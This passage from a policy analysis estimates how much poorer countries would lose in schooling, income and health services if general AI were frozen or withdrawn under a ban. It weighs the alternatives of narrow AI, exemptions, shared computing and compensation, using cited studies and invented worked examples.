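AI can also coach tutors. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which supports human tutors while they teach online. De Simone and colleagues report that pupils whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. In Sierra Leone, teachers said Gemini showed them new ways to explain fractions and place value, but nobody has measured how much this helped their pupils.

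If AI were withdrawn, teachers could keep using lesson plans it had already written. Ministries could also give teachers detailed lesson guides and coaching, an approach called structured pedagogy, which De Simone and colleagues count among the most effective in education. But teachers could no longer ask AI for a new explanation or a lesson adapted to the next day's class.

### The loss in schooling

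The retained share depends on how well permitted tools teach and how many pupils they reach, compared with general AI. All the figures in the table are guesses informed by the trials.

| Case | Effect per pupil, relative to general AI | Pupils reached, relative to general AI | Retained share under a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65% | 60% | **39%** |
| Central | 90% | 75% | **68%** |
| High | 100% | 95% | **95%** |

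The central case assumes that adaptive software teaches almost as well as a chatbot but reaches fewer pupils, because developers must write questions for each subject, language and curriculum. In the low case, pupils benefit greatly from being able to ask questions, and software companies neglect smaller languages. In the high case, governments expand adaptive software nearly as fast as they would have expanded AI tutoring. This is plausible in India. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that Mindspark already serves more than 266,000 pupils in over 2,200 government schools. If general AI would raise a pupil's scores by 0.25 SD, the pupil would lose about 0.08 SD of that under a ban in the central case, 0.15 in the low case and 0.01 in the high case.

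Under a freeze, pupils would keep today's AI tutors, which may already be good enough for many lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools, in which human tutors checked every message that a Google model drafted. The tutors approved 76% of the messages with almost no changes, and pupils who received them did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors.

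Getting pupils to use a tutor is often difficult. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in two American trials, nearly half the children who were left to use an AI reading tutor on their own never did, even though time was set aside for it. Pupils in Nigeria attended 72% of their sessions on average, and in Rajasthan seven of the 22 schools due to use AI dropped out because their teachers had to help update the electoral roll. In another Rajasthan trial, J-PAL found that use of Mindspark, which is adaptive software, fell when the programme cut its support staff and recovered only after the organisers worked with the schools.

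A better model cannot help a pupil who has no device or is absent. If 50 of 100 pupils have access to a device and attend 72% of their sessions, the total benefit is equivalent to 36 pupils attending every session. A model that taught 20% more per session would raise this to the equivalent of about 43 pupils using today's model. Giving devices to the other 50 pupils would raise it to 72, if they attended as often.

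Better models could matter more for young children who cannot yet read. The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone involved teenagers who typed their questions, but the most serious failure in poorer countries is that most ten-year-olds cannot read a simple story. A tutor that could listen to a seven-year-old read aloud in Hausa, detect which sounds the child struggles with and hold the child's attention might help far more than today's chatbots. Narrow speech recognition could do part of this. After a ten-year freeze, pupils might lose 5% to 20% of the full gain, depending largely on whether such a tutor would have needed a more capable general model.

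## Income and economic growth

General AI could also raise incomes directly, by making workers more productive or by doing work that people now do. Forecasts of this effect differ enormously. Economists at the International Monetary Fund project that AI will raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by 0.4% over ten years under present conditions. In his 2024 essay, Amodei imagines growth of about 20% a year in the developing world, which would multiply output by six over the same period. Much of the difference comes from whether forecasters are considering today's chatbots or future systems that could run whole factories.

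### An AI business adviser in Kenya

Trials that measure income are rare. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports one that followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. Some owners, chosen at random, got an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, while the others got a standard business guide. On average, the mentor had no measurable effect on sales or profits.

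The effect depended on how well a business was doing at the start. Stronger businesses did 15% to 20% better with the mentor, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse (the estimates changed between versions of the paper). Both groups asked for advice, but owners of weaker businesses tended to ask about harder problems.

The trial gives little reason to think that withdrawing chatbots like the one it tested would lower small-business income overall. The stronger owners' gains may also overstate the benefit to a country, because a shop that wins customers from its neighbour adds nothing to total income. But newer models may handle hard problems better than GPT-4, and weaker owners would miss that improvement under a freeze.

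### Forecasts built up from tasks

Economists who expect small effects usually start from the tasks that make up people's jobs. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI could help with about 20% of the work done in the United States, that firms would find it profitable to use for 23% of that work within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by a little over 14%. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.66% gain over the decade in productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

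In *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF paper, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to sub-Saharan Africa. They estimated that about 77% of jobs there have little exposure to current AI, compared with about 45% in Europe, and that fewer than 10% of people there use AI. They therefore forecast a tiny gain under present conditions, then calculated how much larger it could be if governments fixed the obstacles to adoption.

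| Part of the high-adoption case | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Productivity under present conditions | 0.2% |
| Faster adoption | +0.8 points |
| Effective AI advice in farming | +0.8 points |
| Use in other sectors that AI now hardly affects | +0.3 points |
| Total productivity gain | 2.1% |
| Extra investment that follows | +1.9 points |
| **Total gain in output** | **4.0%** |

A 4% gain means that output in the tenth year is 4% higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth each year. An income of $5,000 would instead be $5,200. In Inter Press Service's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), the IMF describes the gain under present conditions as "little more than a rounding error". That article gives the gain as 0.2% of output, but the paper gives 0.2% for productivity and 0.4% for output.

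Even the 4% may be hard to reach. Schindler and colleagues stress that it depends on better power, internet connections and skills. They report that 78% of the region's firms suffer regular power cuts, which cost them 8.4% of annual sales on average. Separate IMF work suggests that knock-on effects, such as workers lacking the skills for jobs in growing industries, could subtract about 0.1 percentage points from growth each year, which would remove about a quarter of the gain over ten years. The farming part of the forecast is also uncertain. One study cited as evidence found that farmers who got AI advice by text earned 23% more from farming than similar farmers who did not, but the researchers matched the two groups instead of randomising them.

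Task-based forecasts don't account enough for progress in AI. Acemoglu bases his forecast on what models could do in about 2023 and deliberately leaves out scientific discoveries made with AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. A forecast that holds AI's abilities fixed is a fair guide to what existing models could add as they spread, but not to what later models could add.

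Other forecasts fall between these and Amodei's. WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025) reports an African Development Bank estimate that AI could add $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035, about a third of what the continent produces now. That estimate also depends on skills, trust and investment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030.

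### Which jobs AI would change

The World Bank (2026) estimates that only 4.5% of jobs in poorer countries are at risk from AI automation, about a third of the share in high-income countries. AI raises output partly by replacing labour with cheaper software, so poorer countries also have less to gain from automation. But AI could make 16.2% of their jobs more productive, nearly four for each job at risk.

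Schindler and colleagues are less encouraging about sub-Saharan Africa, where they classify about 13% of jobs as at significant risk of replacement and about 10% as likely to benefit. The two sets of figures come from different countries and different methods of sorting jobs, so they don't directly contradict each other. But economists don't yet agree on whether AI would help more African workers than it would threaten.

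In developing economies, AI could also cause job losses before it brings productivity gains. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* describes research on 135 countries by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization. Workers whose jobs AI could automate, such as office clerks, are often already online, so they could feel the effects quickly, while workers whom AI could help often lack reliable internet access.

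### Amodei's dream scenario

Amodei suggests in an essay that AI could help poorer countries' economies grow 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technologies. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would grow to about $12,400 in ten years. No large region has ever grown that fast for a decade, and the essay gives no model that produces the figure.

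In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the economic theory and conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. That growth would not necessarily reach poorer countries.

### A model of catch-up growth

The most detailed high-end estimate for poorer countries comes from *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Rafael Latham-Proença, who wrote the post, makes grants there to speed up growth in poorer countries. A technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), gives the equations.

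The model starts with a list of all the tasks in an economy, from driving trucks to filing taxes. Either people or machines do each task, and output depends on both:

**Y = (K ÷ f)ᶠ × (AL ÷ (1 − f))¹⁻ᶠ**

Here *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, *A* is how productive they are, and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. All the tasks are necessary, so more trucks are of limited use without more drivers. If machines do 40% of tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by 32% (2⁰·⁴ = 1.32). If they do 90%, doubling them raises output by 87%. Once machines do everything, doubling them doubles output, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines.

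Firms automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper, they take over more tasks, starting with the easiest. The share of tasks they do rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. In the central scenario, the leading economies, including China, automate all their remaining tasks in 15 years, and their growth rises from 2% a year to 18%.

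Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. Latham-Proença bases this lag partly on Comin and Mestieri's history of technology and partly on costs. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. It saves money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates, lack reliable power and skilled managers, and have more physical work, which is harder to automate. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poorer country and the machines' cost halves every three years, that country reaches the same point about ten years later (3 × log₂10 ≈ 10).

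A fixed delay creates a growing gap in income because growth keeps accelerating. The table uses the note's equations and central settings. It covers the 5.4 billion people in poorer countries other than China. Their average income is now about $4,200 and would grow by 2.5% a year without AI.

| Years since the takeoff began | Growth in leading economies | Growth in poorer countries, with the lag | Income per person without the lag | Income per person with the lag |
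|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.5% | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.5% | $4,970 | $4,760 |
| 10 | 12.2% | 2.5% | $7,560 | $5,390 |
| 15 | 18.0% | 4.9% | $16,900 | $6,380 |
| 20 | 18.0% | 12.7% | $42,700 | $9,710 |
| 25 | 18.0% | 18.5% | $108,000 | $21,800 |

After 25 years, people would earn a fifth of what they would have earned without the lag. Latham-Proença estimates the total shortfall over the whole period at about $1.25 quadrillion, discounted at 4% a year.

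The post's best-known figure, $42.6 trillion for a year of faster adoption, is the gain from shortening the lag from ten years to nine. It is more than a third of the world's annual output and comes to about $7,900 per person over the 25 years. Cutting a year from a shorter lag would be worth much more, since the average gain over all ten years is about $125 trillion per year.

General AI transforms poorer countries in both paths of this comparison, so neither path is a ban. The $42.6 trillion is the value of that transformation happening a year sooner.

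### How much the assumptions matter

Latham-Proença cautions that the central number is "too fragile for a literal bet". The note shows how changing one setting at a time affects the result. The table gives these results as shares of the central welfare loss from the lag. This welfare measure counts a 1% rise in income equally for rich and poor people.

| Setting | Central value | Lower value | Loss, as a share of the central case | Higher value | Loss, as a share of the central case |
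|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 10 years | 5 years | 60% | 20 years | 123% |
| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over | 100% | 50% | 37% | 75% | 64% |
| Growth under full automation | 18% | 10% | 52% | 30% | 170% |
| Length of the takeoff | 15 years | 5 years | 147% | 30 years | 40% |

Full automation is the most important assumption. It requires robots that can do most physical work, from cooking to construction, as well as AI that can do office work. If machines took over only half of the remaining tasks, growth in leading economies would peak at 7.7% instead of 18%. The income gap after 25 years would then be less than twofold instead of fivefold.

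The 18% comes from a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their example, machines worth $1 produce $0.50 of output and lose 10% of their value each year. The economy reinvests 56% of its output, so it grows by 18% a year (0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10). If it reinvested only 25%, growth would be 2.5%. Korinek and Suh expect people to save more because new machines earn such high returns, but nobody has seen an economy sustain that rate of saving on a large scale. Shortages of land, energy or minerals could also slow growth. But Latham-Proença thinks growth could exceed 18%, because automated research could make it keep accelerating.

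The result also depends heavily on the last few years of the period. The note's equations imply that about three-quarters of the $42.6 trillion arises in years 20 to 25, which are the hardest to predict and when incomes would be changing fastest.

Poorer countries might not get the same boost, even eventually. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) used 1,097 five-year periods from different countries' histories to measure how long countries take to leave the bottom group, defined by the 1975 cutoff for the lowest quarter. The average was 16 years for capital per worker and 44 years for productivity. Countries with below-median education and skills took an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above the median.

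Better-educated countries also tend to have better managers and governments, so these differences do not prove that education causes catch-up. But they do show that countries often acquire machines long before they use them well. A country that never automated as fully as the leaders would fall further behind, and gain less from general AI, than the model implies.

### Objections and replies

Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. Latham-Proença replies that people who expected rapid AI progress have forecast more accurately over the past five years. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume AI's abilities won't improve, but it is weaker evidence about economic growth, because models have improved much faster than national output.

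Even when asked to assume rapid AI progress, AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast growth of about 5% a year in 2050, far below the model's 18%. Latham-Proença responds that these forecasters allow for regulation and other obstacles, while the model describes what would happen if machines took over everything. This explains the difference, but it also means the 18% depends on machines taking over everything, and the post gives no estimate of how likely that is.

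Latham-Proença largely concedes a further objection, that AI might automate office work but not physical work. In that case, poorer countries, which have many young workers, could specialise in goods that still required manual labour, and the post's main argument would matter much less.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, argued that the model is too optimistic about poorer countries, many of which have still not fully adopted electricity or computers. Countries that did catch up usually began with low-wage exports and invested the earnings, a route that AI could close. Latham-Proença agrees that a permanent shortfall is possible and says that including one would strengthen the case for helping these countries catch up. But it would also reduce the estimated loss from a ban, because poorer countries would have less to gain from general AI.

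Others think AI itself could shorten the lag. A Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find engineers might get the expertise it needs from a chatbot. Imam and Temple describe a precedent in the Indian state of Kerala, where fishermen used mobile phones to compare prices before choosing where to land their catch. The phones spread quickly because they solved a specific problem, a lack of price information. General AI could have a similar effect wherever expertise is the main thing missing, but it would not supply the plant with power or capital.

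### How general AI could make poorer countries poorer

All the estimates so far count general AI as a gain, but Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that it could reverse much of what poorer countries have gained from trade. These countries mostly sell cheap labour and natural resources, and AI tends to reduce the need for both. If a country exports $10 billion of clothing a year and automation abroad pushes the price down by 20%, the country can buy $2 billion less in imports for the same output, whether or not it uses AI itself.

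AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) explains how AI could block the route by which South Korea and other countries grew rich. These countries began with simple exports such as textiles, which needed little capital, and used the earnings and skills to move into more advanced industries. If garment factories need expensive automated equipment to compete, a new entrant cannot rely on low wages. Fewer workers also learn skills they can take to other firms if export factories employ few people.

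AI could also close off the main alternative, selling services online. Kenya plans to create a million jobs in five years in call centres and other outsourced office work. Chatbots can already do some of this work cheaply. AI Frontiers cites an expected loss of about half a million outsourcing jobs in India over three years. That is fewer than one in 1,000 Indian workers, but these jobs pay well and earn foreign currency.

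Estimates for manufacturing are less reliable. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* reports that automation could eliminate up to 60% of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. AI Frontiers gives the same figure but says the losses could take 15 years. The figure is best read as a guess about what machines could do. The Center's post adds that poorer countries have weaker welfare systems and less money to retrain people who lose their jobs.

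### Would a ban protect those jobs?

Manufacturing was already providing fewer jobs before general AI arrived, and a ban would not reverse that trend. For two decades, industry's share of employment in many countries has peaked earlier, and at lower incomes, than it did in the countries that industrialised before them.

A ban on general AI would not stop most factory automation, which relies largely on narrow systems that each do one kind of task, such as cutting cloth, inspecting fabric or placing components on a circuit board. Poorer countries would therefore face much of the threat to manufacturing with or without a ban. A ban would protect factory jobs mainly from future robots that could switch between tasks as people do.

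Such robots might take many years to undercut the lowest wages. In Latham-Proença's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year and a worker in Lilongwe costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to the worker's. The robot would become competitive sooner if it produced more than the worker, or if making goods near rich customers saved on shipping.

Poorer countries could also gain from automation abroad. Their imports would be cheaper, and richer foreign customers would want more of their minerals and more holidays there. Latham-Proença expects these opportunities to be real but narrow. Rethink Priorities warns that demand for minerals could strengthen corrupt governments, pointing to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which dominates the world's cobalt supply but remains one of the poorest countries.

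The case that general AI harms workers in poorer countries is strongest for call centres and other online services, where it already competes with them directly. The case is weaker for manufacturing, where a ban would remove only part of the competition. Countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines have more online service work to lose than a country that mostly grows food for its own people.

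### What follows for a freeze and a withdrawal

Where general AI would do harm, a ban would benefit people, and an estimate of the loss should subtract that benefit. In the invented example below, a country produces $100 billion a year. Some years from now, today's models would add $3 billion through higher productivity but cost the country $1 billion in lost exports. Better models would add another $4 billion and cost another $3 billion. For simplicity, narrow tools replace none of the gains.

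| Ban | Productivity gains lost | Export losses avoided | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze | $4 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Worldwide withdrawal | $7 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| Withdrawal in this country only | $7 billion | None | $7 billion |

If better models would reduce the country's exports by $5 billion instead of $3 billion, the worldwide freeze would leave it $1 billion better off. A poorer country would do worst by withdrawing the technology alone, because its firms would lose it while competitors abroad kept it. A freeze would not protect call-centre workers whom existing chatbots can replace, since companies could keep using those chatbots.

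On the IMF's figures, poorer countries would lose far less if a ban froze general AI at its current abilities than if it withdrew existing models. Most of the 4% gain in the high-adoption case comes from spreading abilities that AI already has. A ten-year freeze would reduce sub-Saharan Africa's output in the tenth year by about 0.6% if better models were needed only to extend AI to sectors it now hardly affects, and by about 2.1% if they were also needed for the farming gains. A withdrawal would reduce output by up to 4%, minus whatever narrow AI could still provide.

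In the catch-up model, poorer countries would lose nearly the same amount of growth under either kind of ban. Existing models cannot automate a whole economy, so keeping them would preserve little of the growth that Latham-Proença describes. Aguirre's narrower ban would probably block most of it too, because full automation requires AI that works without supervision. In the central scenario, poorer countries get no boost during the first ten years of the takeoff, so most of the loss would come long after the ban began.

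## How much narrow AI could deliver instead

Some supporters of a ban argue that poorer countries would lose little, because permitted tools could do most of what people want from AI.

### The case that little would be lost

Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* proposes banning highly autonomous general AI, and its chapter *Engineering the future* argues that humanity might "lose surprisingly little" by doing without it. People have barely begun to use the AI they have, and many of the best systems for speech, images and scientific prediction are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. That is on the order of 10²⁰ operations, far below the 10²² at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval. Aguirre adds that medicine already has talented researchers, who need powerful tools more than replacements.

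Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But people could still build general AI later, once they knew how to make it safe, whereas they might not recover from a catastrophe.

Government purchases seem to support the argument. The World Bank sorted more than 6 million public contracts and found about 15,800 purchases of AI. Of these, 78.5% were for systems that predict or optimise, and only 7.6% for generative AI. High-income countries signed four-fifths of the contracts, but predictive systems also dominate in poorer countries.

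Some narrow AI systems have clear benefits. Clinics in Bangladesh screened about 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease when AI read the images. Kenya's courts use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, and more of the mediations now succeed. In Kenyan pharmacies, software checks malaria test results so that subsidies can go to people who are infected. This lowered the cost of treating each infected person.

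However, contracts record what governments have paid for, which may not be what helps people most. They also undercount generative AI, because it is newer and some uses, such as a teacher using a free chatbot, involve no contract. The figures are therefore good evidence that narrow AI is useful now, but weak evidence about what people would miss in 2036.

### Small AI is often general AI

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says developing economies can benefit from AI without large models or big data centres. He recommends "small AI", which the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices. The brief also reports that less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, so they would lose little at first if ChatGPT disappeared.

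But not all small AI is narrow. Of the five small-AI tools that the World Bank describes in most detail, only Nuru and Cough Against TB are narrow. The other three use generative models. They are PROMPTS, the mathematics tutor Rori, and Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call. Withdrawing those models would end all three tools in their present form.

Aguirre's "Tool AI" is also broader than narrow AI, because it includes general systems that lack autonomy. Keep The Future Human quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if developers kept refining them. This is an expert guess about a freeze that still allows refinement. Neither Webb nor Aguirre shows that people would lose little if governments withdrew every general model.

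### Who would build all the narrow tools?

A general model can answer a question about malaria in Swahili and another about school admissions in Hindi. Without it, someone would have to fund, build and maintain a separate tool for each job. The World Bank warns that companies may not do so, because poor users cannot pay enough to cover the cost. Predictive medical tools also often need large sets of local patient records, which language models can largely do without.

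One reply is that general models work badly for many users in poorer countries. In tests on 16 African languages, large language models were on average about 45 percentage points less accurate than in English and French. ChatGPT recognised only 10% to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak, although newer models may do better.

Governments can also build language tools themselves. India's BHASHINI programme offers more than 350 models that recognise speech, translate or read text aloud, covering 22 languages. In Malawi, a partnership that includes the World Bank signed agreements with broadcasters and government agencies to use their recordings. This increased the supply of good Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of under $10 an hour.

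This reply is more convincing for languages than for tasks. Once engineers have built a speech recogniser for Chichewa, other Chichewa tools can use it, but a tool that recognises the signs of tuberculosis doesn't help with a difficult pregnancy.

### What the two approaches might cost

In this invented example, a health ministry wants to offer phone advice in six languages on pregnancy, childhood fever, tuberculosis, vaccines and diabetes. It expects a million consultations a year. It can either build five narrow tools that match questions to answers written by nurses, or adapt one general model.

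Two of the prices are based on real figures. Speech data costs $10 an hour, the upper estimate from Malawi, and the ministry buys 1,000 hours in each language. The general model costs $0.04 per consultation, which is what GPT-4o cost per patient in the Kenyan clinic trial. The other figures are assumptions, including annual upkeep of 20% of the cost of building and testing.

| Cost over five years | Five narrow tools | One adapted general model |
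|---|---|---|
| Speech data in six languages | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Building or adapting | 5 × $100,000 = $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Testing each subject in each language | 30 × $20,000 = $600,000 | 30 × $10,000 = $300,000 |
| Upkeep | $1,100,000 | $800,000 |
| Model fees | – | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,260,000** | **$1,860,000** |

The narrow tools cost about a fifth more, at $0.45 per consultation instead of $0.37, a difference a donor could easily cover. The narrow approach would be much cheaper for one subject, at $500,000 against $1.38 million for general AI, but more than twice as expensive for 20 subjects, at $8.9 million against $3.7 million. Withdrawing general AI would therefore do most harm to people with less common problems, for which nobody would pay to build a separate tool.

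Because of model fees, the five narrow tools would become cheaper above 3 million consultations a year, unless the ministry switched to a less expensive model. The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. At the 2024 price, a million consultations would cost $350 if each used 5,000 tokens.

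The comparison also assumes that both approaches give equally good advice. A caller whose question does not match a prepared answer would get less help from the narrow tools, whatever they cost.

### Narrow tools that depend on general models

Developers often make small or specialised tools from large general models. They can fine-tune a model by training it further on a small specialised dataset, or use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher". A third method is continued pretraining. Developers from across Latin America, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, used it to make Latam-GPT by training Meta's Llama 3 on a large body of regional text. Training a model from scratch avoids relying on a general model, but it takes far more data, computing and skill.

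General AI also helps people prepare the data that narrow tools learn from. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers need powerful models to generate large amounts of good artificial training data. Researchers can also use these models to label real data. World Bank staff used GPT-5, a general model, to sort the 6 million contracts behind the finding that governments mostly buy predictive AI.

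The main reply is that much of what developers need already exists. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion was about as capable, and the World Bank says models of that size can run offline on a phone or laptop. Developers could keep adapting such models under a freeze.

If general AI were withdrawn, developers would lose the large models they use to train smaller ones, but many narrow tools never needed them. X-ray software is trained on X-rays, and weather models on weather records. A small model can also beat a large one at a single task, as one did at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. Tools that work with language depend most on large models. A withdrawal would probably harm existing narrow tools less than future ones, because small teams would write software and prepare data more slowly without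 general AI.

### People who cannot name their problem

Narrow tools usually require the user to know what kind of problem they have. A farmer who photographs a leaf for Nuru already suspects the plant is diseased. A mother who feels unwell after giving birth may not know whether she needs advice about infection, blood loss or depression. A chatbot can ask her questions until the problem becomes clearer.

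Records from Ask Viamo Anything suggest that people learn to use conversation this way. Newcomers usually have one exchange about one or two topics. After using the service five to ten times, they have about five exchanges on three to five topics. Some of this increase may be because people who find the service useless stop calling.

Defenders of narrow AI can answer that a person could hold the conversation instead. A nurse can listen to the mother and then choose the right test or narrow tool, but this works only in places that have a nurse.

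They can also point out that chatbots misunderstand people. In one study, researchers replaced one key term in formal Arabic sentences with its everyday Egyptian equivalent, and a leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%. People with little schooling are the most likely to speak only a dialect, so chatbots may work worst for those who most need to talk to one. But developers can reduce this problem with better language data, whereas a narrow tool cannot ask about a problem that its designers left out. Of the four objections, this one lowers the retained share under a withdrawal the most.

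### Choosing the next research question

Critics of a ban argue that, without general AI, scientists would not know the best questions to ask or which specialised tools to build. AlphaFold, for example, can predict a protein's shape, but scientists still have to choose which protein to study.

Supporters of a ban reply that a system only as intelligent as a person would, by definition, choose questions no better than a person does. A much more intelligent system might choose better, but it would bring the danger that a ban is meant to prevent. But they overlook how many copies of a system could run at once. Amodei's forecast of rapid medical progress depends on running millions of copies of a capable system, which could follow many leads that scientists have no time for.

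Aguirre expects human researchers with better tools to do this work instead. Poorer countries have fewer researchers, and many of them leave. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there, according to Dennis and colleagues. Scientists in rich countries would therefore choose most of the research questions, and few would choose to study a parasite found only in poor villages. General AI would not automatically correct this, since whoever paid for it would decide what it worked on.

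### A procedure for judging the retained share

The following steps give a rough retained share for any tool in a given year.

1. Describe the best general AI that people would have used for the task that year without a ban, and what they would have gained from it.
2. Check whether the ban would permit that tool or an earlier version of it. If the law is unclear, work out a separate result for each ruling.
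3. Find the best permitted substitute, including one that uses no AI, and compare its benefit per user with that of the general tool. Use results from ordinary clinics or schools where possible. One AI tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took, because the clinic's lighting differed from that in its training images.
4. Estimate how many of the same people the substitute would reach, given its languages, the devices it needs and who would pay for it.
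5. Ask whether developers could keep the substitute up to date without general AI. If not, lower its quality in later years.
6. Multiply relative quality by relative reach.

Some tasks look narrow but require broad knowledge. Keep The Future Human gives the example of driving, where a self-driving car must understand a great deal about the world to be safe enough. Reading an X-ray is a narrower task than deciding what treatment a patient needs.

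A medical chatbot built on a small language model is a borderline case between narrow and general AI. Suppose that, without a ban, mothers in a rural district would text their questions to a large general model, and that a charity has also adapted a 3.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about pregnancy in Swahili. The chatbot's purpose is narrow, but the underlying model can discuss almost anything. If regulators prohibited it, the charity would instead use software that sorts questions into categories and sends answers written by nurses.

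| Ruling under a withdrawal | Quality relative to the large model | Reach relative to the large model | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot permitted | 80% | 100% | **80%** |
| Small chatbot prohibited | 50% | 80% | **40%** |

These percentages are guesses. The small chatbot loses some quality because small models do worse on complex and open-ended questions. The sorting software loses more because it cannot ask follow-up questions, and it reaches fewer mothers because nurses must write and check the answers in each language. If both rulings were equally likely, the average would be 60%, but mothers would have either a slightly worse chatbot or no chatbot, depending on the ruling.

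Under a freeze, mothers would keep the large model, so the ruling would matter much less.

### Exemptions

An exemption is the cheapest way to raise the retained share. In the example, permitting the small chatbot raises the share from 40% to 80% without anyone paying for a new tool. Lawmakers could exempt models below a certain size, or approve particular services in health, farming and schooling. Governments would still have to pay inspectors to check that nobody used an exemption to run prohibited systems.

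Exemptions conflict with another aim of people who want a ban. Aguirre warns that users can strip the safeguards from any model they can download, and therefore wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models. Downloadable models are also the ones a ministry can run on its own computers without paying a fee for each use. One compromise would permit a medical chatbot only on servers that the ministry or an approved company controls. That would be safer but would exclude clinics that need a model to work offline.

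Access to open models may shrink even without a ban. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that developers released openly fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. If that trend continues, poorer countries will depend more on companies' prices and terms, and they may already lack some of what a ban would take from them.

### Computing and public money

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways to share computing. Several countries could split the cost of a common pool, as European governments do for particle physics at CERN, or funders could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. The money could come from governments, charities, development banks, AI companies or cloud providers. The United States, Britain and the European Union already fund public computing for AI, but such schemes are mostly in high-income countries.

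In a larger effort, India's government gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 H100 chips for six months to train models for India. Buying that many would cost about $125 million at the 2025 price. Running for the full six months at typical efficiency, the chips could perform more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the MIRI draft's limit for training. A freeze could therefore stop poorer countries from training their own large models from scratch, however much computing they received. They could still use shared computing to adapt existing models and train narrow ones.

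Public money could also pay for narrow tools that companies would neglect. In the chatbot example, a grant might let the charity hire more nurses and translators to improve the sorting software. If that raised the software's quality from 50% to 60% and its reach from 80% to 100%, the retained share would rise from 40% to 60%, even with the chatbot banned. The World Bank also suggests that governments buying AI tools favour those that run offline and keep data in the country over those that top model rankings.

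### Who would pay compensation?

Money could compensate people for losses that no permitted tool can offset. Dennis and colleagues list cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund as ways to spread AI's profits. A ban would reduce those profits, and a withdrawal would eliminate many of them, so most of the money would have to come from taxpayers in the countries that wanted the ban.

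Those countries would have a reason to pay, because a worldwide ban depends on poorer countries joining it and helping to enforce it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing AI's benefits could encourage governments to join international agreements. They also warn that powerful countries could use such benefits to pressure weaker ones.

Paying even $1 a year for each of the 6.8 billion people in poorer countries would cost $6.8 billion, slightly more than the world spent on fighting tuberculosis in 2025.

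The record of similar promises is mixed. The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides training and equipment, but its main fund for this work depends on voluntary contributions and amounts to roughly €100 million a year for about 150 countries.

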